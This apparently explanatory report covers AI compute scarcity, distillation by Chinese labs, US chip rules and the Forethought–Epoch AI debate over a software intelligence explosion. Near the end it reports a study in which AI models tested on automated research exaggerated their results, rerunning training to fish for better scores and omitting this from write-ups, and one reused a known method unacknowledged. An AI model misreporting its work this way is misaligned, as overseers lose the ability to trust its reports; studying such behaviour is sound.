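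But DeepSeek published its methods, so American companies could use them too. If both sides adopt the same improvement, a company with ten times as much compute keeps its tenfold advantage, or widens it if the improvement works better at scale. The richer laboratories can also run more experiments, which use most of AI companies' compute. These laboratories pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for the cost of living. Transformers, scaling laws and reasoning models all came from OpenAI or Google. Ho concludes that scarcity gives no overall advantage in finding new methods.

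Copying favours the follower more clearly. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* (2026) describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory jumps ahead with a new method and others then work out how it did so. Followers can also train their models on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude.

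Distillation has limits. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 kept most of its ability in mathematics but less of its ability in difficult science.

| Model | Parameters in use (billions) | MATH, a mathematics test | GPQA, a science test |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 | 97% | 72% |
| Distilled, large | 32 | 94% | 62% |
| Distilled, medium | 7 | 93% | 49% |
| Distilled, small | 1.5 | 84% | 34% |

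Ho guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broadly similar ability several-fold, but not tenfold. Part of this saving appears only because the accounting leaves out the compute that went into the stronger model, so a laboratory that relies on distillation is using someone else's chips in place of its own.

### How far behind

Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months, on Epoch AI's combined index of test scores. This lag looks small given how large China's chip shortage is, so Chinese software might be unusually efficient.

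By a rough calculation, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute can be less than a year behind. The calculation assumes that both have the same software at every date and that both increase their compute fivefold each year. If software improves threefold each year, the follower's effective compute grows fifteenfold, and it reaches the leader's present level in about ten months. If software improves tenfold each year, this takes about seven months. The follower never closes the gap, because the leader's effective compute grows at the same rate.

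Efficiency helps a developer more when its target is fixed. Much business use of AI needs only a model that is good enough, and Chinese companies have done very well in that market. In July 2026 the five most used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, were all Chinese, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking exaggerates their position, because most people who use Claude, for example, don't go through OpenRouter. Even so, these companies' success is the clearest case of software replacing chips. Better cores similarly let the Atomic Energy Commission meet a fixed schedule with its existing plants.

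Chinese laboratories have also had more and better chips than Huawei's output suggests. Some trained their models on Nvidia chips rented abroad. According to The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* (2026), as summarised in Parekh's *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* (2026), such chips were vital to training Moonshot's Kimi K3 in summer 2026. K3's success is therefore poor evidence of what software can achieve on Chinese hardware.

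The United States has moved to close that route with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a licence for data centres that use advanced chips to provide significant computing power to companies based in China, and existing centres have 90 days to obtain one (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Moonshot has dropped a planned $150 million deal in Indonesia. Alibaba has warned that the rule could affect its expansion abroad (Chan, *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, 2026).

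Experts told AFP that the restrictions give China a stronger reason to develop its own chips (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026). Developing them will take years. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead over Huawei in the supply of fast memory for AI chips to narrow from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028, while Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory triples.

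Anthropic and OpenAI have been policing distillation much more aggressively since September. In October, DeepSeek researchers estimated internally that the gap with the best American models, then three to six months, could widen to nine months if distillation became impossible. They made that estimate before the rule on rented chips. Because Chinese laboratories are losing access to American models and rented chips at the same time, a wider gap in 2027 would show that they had depended on American technology, but not which of the two they had needed more.

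## Whether automated research could outrun a fixed supply of chips, 2025–2026

No leading developer, even in China, has yet had to rely on better software alone. The question of how fast software would improve if compute stopped growing became more urgent in 2025, because AI companies were trying to automate their research. If they succeeded, a laboratory could run thousands of AI researchers on its existing chips, and every improvement they found would let the same chips run more of them.

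Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI, started the current dispute in March 2025 with *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* A software intelligence explosion would be AI progress that keeps accelerating through better software, with no additional hardware. The paper weighs the growing number of AI researchers against the growing difficulty of finding improvements. Bomb design had no such feedback loop, because a better core saved plutonium but didn't add physicists to Los Alamos.

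### Research that improves the researchers

Whether the loop speeds up or slows down depends on the returns to research, the number of times software efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once. Returns tend to be low when researchers have already made the easy discoveries. If returns are above one, each improvement adds enough research effort to make the next one come sooner.

If researchers never duplicate each other's work, each doubling of efficiency takes about 11% less time than the one before when returns are 1.2, and about 15% more when returns are 0.83. In the second case, progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

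The figure of 0.83 for the chess program Stockfish comes from Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* Stockfish's developers record how much each change improves its play and how many tests they run, so the data are unusually good. The standard error is 0.15, so the true value could be above one. Epoch AI's central estimates for four other kinds of software exceeded one, but each relied on a single average growth rate. The paper also cites an estimate of 0.32 for the American economy as a whole.

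Software research therefore seems unusually productive. But these estimates assume that research effort alone improves software, and Epoch AI warned that experiments probably matter a great deal too. AI researchers have to train models to test their ideas, and training uses chips.

### The production function and its ceiling

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to make an output. The one at the centre of this dispute has a constant elasticity of substitution:

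Y = [αK^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here Y is the pace of software progress, K is the compute available for research, and L is research labour, human or artificial. All three equal 1 today. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of compute relative to labour. The parameter ρ sets how easily one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how strongly a cost-conscious laboratory responds to changes in relative prices. If σ is 0.7 and staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute, the laboratory will use about 0.7% more compute per person.

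When ρ is negative, σ is below one, and the inputs are complements. The speed of progress then has a ceiling if compute stays fixed. As L grows without limit, L^ρ shrinks to zero, and the formula reduces to α^(1/ρ). Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives the standard example, in which the two inputs have equal weight and ρ is −0.2. The ceiling is then one half to the power of −5, or 32, so even an unlimited supply of superhuman researchers could make software progress at most 32 times as fast as today. If ρ were −1, the ceiling would be twice today's speed.

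The table applies the formula with equal weights and fixed compute. It shows how many times faster software would progress with more research labour.

| ρ | Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times | 1 million times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10 | 24 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 18 | 109 | 1,024 |
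| 0 | 1 | 3.2 | 32 | 1,000 | no ceiling |

The ceiling is so sensitive to ρ because its exponent contains 1/ρ. Halving ρ squares the ceiling, so going from −0.2 to −0.1 raises it from 32 to 1,024.

The lower rows are hard to tell apart using ordinary economic data. Forethought points out that in studies, the ratio of labour to capital often changes by only about a factor of two. If labour doubles, the formula gives a pace of 1.38 when ρ is −0.4 and 1.41 when ρ is zero. A measurement error of 2% or 3% could hide that difference, even though the pace has a ceiling of about six when ρ is −0.4 and no ceiling when ρ is zero.

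The ceiling also depends strongly on the weight α, which the standard example sets at one half. If the inputs are at today's levels and laboratories spend efficiently, α equals compute's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guess that this share is about two thirds at leading AI companies. Raising α from one half to two thirds lowers the ceiling at ρ = −0.2 from 32 to less than 8.

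### Epoch AI's case for a bottleneck

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that researchers and experiments are probably complements. Automated researchers could speed up progress for a while, but they would soon need more chips to test their ideas. Making chips is physical work, and AI could speed it up only if it spread through the whole semiconductor supply chain and probably well beyond it.

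Epoch AI admits that nobody has a good estimate of the elasticity for AI research, so it cites a 2014 study of American manufacturing by the economists Oberfield and Raval, who put the elasticity between labour and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI thinks a value that low would stop a software-only acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

Forethought couldn't find the source of the tenfold limit, so it tried to reconstruct the figure. An elasticity of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, which caps the pace of progress at roughly six times today's. Progress at that pace would still accumulate, so the cap limits the total improvement only in combination with the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which would slow progress once extra researchers could no longer speed it up.

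Epoch AI also notes that, of the fields it studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest software progress, each about three- to fourfold a year. This fits the view that experiments drive progress. But investment could explain much of the pattern, because investors who expected AI to succeed paid for more chips and more researchers at the same time.

Epoch AI also cites past automation as a reason for doubt. Software libraries and AI coding tools already do much of the programming in research, yet they haven't caused an explosion of discoveries. This is evidence that the research tasks people still do limit the gains from automating the others. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if AI did all of them, as Epoch AI partly concedes.

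The history of AI provides more direct support. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that the largest ones took a great deal of compute to develop and test. Small versions of these advances did not show how well they would work at larger scale. This agrees with the finding that the Transformer's advantage grew with scale. In Forethought's own interviews for *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, most researchers named the time experiments take to run as the main constraint.

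Epoch AI concludes that a software-only acceleration is unlikely, though it can't rule out that AI research is an exception with an elasticity of one or more.

### Forethought's reply

Forethought accepts that compute might become a bottleneck but thinks Epoch AI relies on estimates from the wrong industries. Economic estimates of ρ run from about −1.2 to −0.15, which would cap software progress at between 2 and 100 times today's pace. Forethought considers a cap below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. Researchers with unlimited time could save compute in ways that have few equivalents in a washing machine factory. They could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop failures early and optimise every part of the code.

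On this basis, it estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0. But the argument starts with a judgement about the ceiling and works out which ρ would produce it, so the formula adds little to that judgement. Forethought suggests that a sceptic could simply accept a low ceiling.

Its more important objection is that research depends on experiments rather than on compute itself, and better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If an improvement halves the compute needed to train a model of given ability, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on the same chips. The improvement also doubles the number of AI researchers those chips can run, so experiments and researchers increase together and there may be no fixed input to cause a bottleneck.

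Sceptics can answer that only experiments close in size to the largest training runs are informative. On this view, software progress does not let laboratories run more of them, because laboratories use the savings to train more capable models, and the experiments have to keep up. Forethought replies that, if this were right, software progress should have slowed over the past decade, but it did not, even though the number of such experiments fell as the largest runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI compute.

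That is a good reply to the view that progress depends only on the number of near-frontier experiments. It is weaker against the view that experiments and researchers both matter, because companies were hiring rapidly in the same years. More researchers could have made up for fewer large experiments for a time, even if they could not do so indefinitely.

Forethought also argues that studies covering longer periods tend to find higher elasticities, perhaps because businesses need time to reorganise around a plentiful input. Automated researchers might reorganise in days or weeks. Forethought adds that economic studies count workers without allowing for their becoming smarter or thinking faster. In a survey it cites, the median guess of eight AI researchers was that progress would be six times as fast if everyone in the field were as good as its best people. Forethought also argues that a laboratory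 needs only one way around the bottleneck, such as better use of existing models.

### How large an acceleration Forethought expects

Forethought gives a 10–40% chance that software gains alone will multiply effective training compute by at least 100,000 in less than a year. Effective compute counts better software as if it were extra chips.

Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (August 2025) gave a fuller forecast. It begins when AI systems can replace every researcher at a company. Thirty AI systems, each as capable as a human researcher but thinking 30 times as fast, replace each human, which multiplies research labour by 900. Compute stays constant from then on.

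| AI progress at the recent rate | Chance of achieving it within a year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | about 60% | about 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | about 20% | about 10% |

Effective compute has recently grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, three years of progress is a thousandfold gain and ten years is a ten-billionfold gain. The earlier forecast of a 100,000-fold gain lies between the two, and its probability range is consistent with the table.

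These probabilities apply only once AI has fully automated the research. The model also assumes an elasticity of exactly one, which removes the ceiling that Epoch AI is worried about. Its other inputs are partly guesses. The initial speed-up in software progress ranges from 2 to 32 times, with a median of 8, and returns to research range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Forethought says it doesn't put much faith in the exact numbers.

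The two organisations disagree less about the initial speed-up than about what would follow it. With equal weights, 900 times the labour speeds up progress nearly fivefold if ρ is −0.4, tenfold if it is −0.2 and 30-fold if it is zero. A sceptic who accepts Epoch AI's elasticity could therefore still expect several years of software progress in one year, at least until new ideas became much harder to find.

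### Two estimates from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research directly. They collected 27 observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from various years between 2014 and 2024. Their method relies on how companies respond to prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to staff, a company will use much more compute per person if it can easily substitute one for the other, but hardly any more if it needs the two in fixed proportions.

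In their first version, the inputs were labour and the total compute used for research. They estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which makes the two strong substitutes. In the second, they replaced total compute with the number of experiments a company could run near the scale of its largest models, and the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

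The results differ because compute became cheaper while large experiments became more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment of fixed size becomes ten times cheaper, but one that uses 1% as much compute as the largest run becomes ten times more expensive.

Over these years, the companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. The interpretation depends on whether small experiments are good enough. If they are, the companies were buying something that had become cheap relative to staff, and they were probably using it in place of staff. If research needs large experiments, which had become more expensive, the companies probably spent a larger share on them because they couldn't do without them.

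The forecast depends heavily on this choice. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a software-only explosion is possible with an elasticity above one if the returns to research are high enough. With an elasticity below one, it is possible only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. Human researchers could then set off an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

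Neither estimate is strong evidence. The companies do not publish how much compute they use for research, so Whitfill and Wu relied on a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. They applied that ratio to every company and year, so the number of near-frontier experiments never changes in their data, and the second estimate depends on how the number of staff changed. They acknowledge that it could be badly wrong.

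The first version has better data, but allowing for the size of the largest training runs reduced its estimate from 2.58 to about zero. If that version described AI research correctly, the estimate should not have changed.

### Beyond the range of the evidence

Parker Whitfill returned to the subject in November 2025 with Anson Ho of Epoch AI. They doubt that any existing model can settle the question. Economists designed the standard model of research for whole economies, in which the number of researchers and their productivity grow by a few percent a year. But in a software intelligence explosion, research labour might grow a thousandfold in a few years.

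At that distance, the model gives absurd results. It places no limit on how much research people can do in parallel, so it predicts that enough researchers would make almost unlimited progress almost at once. Even an infinite number of brilliant researchers could not do that in five minutes, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

The elasticity formula has the same weakness. If nobody has tested it across a thousandfold change in labour, it can support neither a firm ceiling of six nor the claim that progress would reach 30 times today's pace. The formula also covers only the compute and labour available at one moment, so it needs a second equation to show how discoveries build up and make later research more productive.

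The inputs are also difficult to measure. One common method counts published papers in a field, but this leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, language models use residual connections, a technique developed largely through work on image recognition.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated returns to research from OpenAI's growth since late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while software efficiency in the field improved about threefold. If compute makes up two thirds of the research input and labour one third, these figures imply returns of just under one. But if compute stayed fixed, only labour could grow, and the returns would fall to about 0.3. The same correction brings all their central estimates below one, so the feedback loop would slow down.

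Forethought also corrects for compute but still gets a median of 1.2, partly because it allows for AI researchers becoming smarter as well as more numerous. Much of the dispute is therefore about how much intelligence adds to research. Nobody knows whether a researcher who is twice as capable gets as much done as two ordinary ones or a hundred, and Ho and Whitfill point out that there is very little data.

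A model of the loop requires an estimate of how much a given improvement in software increases the output of AI researchers. History offers no good analogue for that number, because discoveries in most fields do not directly make the researchers more capable. However, in his 2024 essays, *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner likened the step from human-level AI to superintelligence to the step from the atomic bomb to the hydrogen bomb.

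The comparison shows how much more powerful a second invention can be than the first. But it is poor evidence about research with a fixed supply, because American output of fissile material had grown roughly tenfold in the five years before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test. The bomb's designers were also human, and their success did not make them more intelligent.

### Testing AI researchers

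By 2026 AI was doing a good deal of research at the leading companies. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, OpenAI says its researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol throughout development, from fixing training systems to running experiments. Anthropic said in June that Claude could handle the incremental work between major advances, with humans making only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. It added that full self-improvement, in which a model designs its successor without human help, had not yet happened.

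Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, tested whether AI models could carry out a whole research project, from idea to result. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of chip time, worth thousands of dollars, and no internet access. Each had to invent a new post-training method that would beat a strong existing one. Owen and Bye compared the results with a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing it.

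Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading. But it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% after Owen and Bye adjusted for that and left out improvements that came from repeated runs. Sol also seems to have copied earlier methods rather than invented one. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Both models exaggerated what they had done. When they made little progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's working notes described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A laboratory would therefore have to check such work carefully, which would take some of the human time that automation was meant to save.

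OpenAI and Anthropic released stronger models before Owen and Bye finished. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 had probably learned about the human method in training. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method from memory, without acknowledging the source. Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it but gave up after several failed experiments. Neither matched the original result, which suggests that carrying out an idea well was difficult even for a model that already knew it.

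Owen and Bye's test is demanding in one respect, because it compares a single attempt by each model with a human method that had already succeeded, and human researchers have many failures they never publish. One method is also a small sample. Owen and Bye stress that AI has improved very quickly and that models from a year earlier would have done far worse.

More recent evidence still shows a gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on six models' attempts at tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard that Epoch AI expects of its employees. These tasks are a broader test than inventing a training method, but much of a research project consists of this kind of work.

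In Owen and Bye's test, the models had more chips than they could use well. Research ability was the scarce input, whereas Epoch AI predicts that compute will be scarce after full automation. The result is evidence that research had not been fully automated by October 2026. It does not help distinguish a ρ of −0.4 from one near zero, because Owen and Bye did not vary the amount of compute.

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments to test whether automated research could outrun a fixed supply of chips. A laboratory could randomly assign different compute budgets to its researchers and measure how much less those with smaller budgets discovered. It could also test how often methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they usually did, AI researchers could make progress with small experiments, and a fixed supply of chips would matter less. The obstacle is cost, because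 testing a method at the largest scale takes a training run of that size, which only a few companies can afford.
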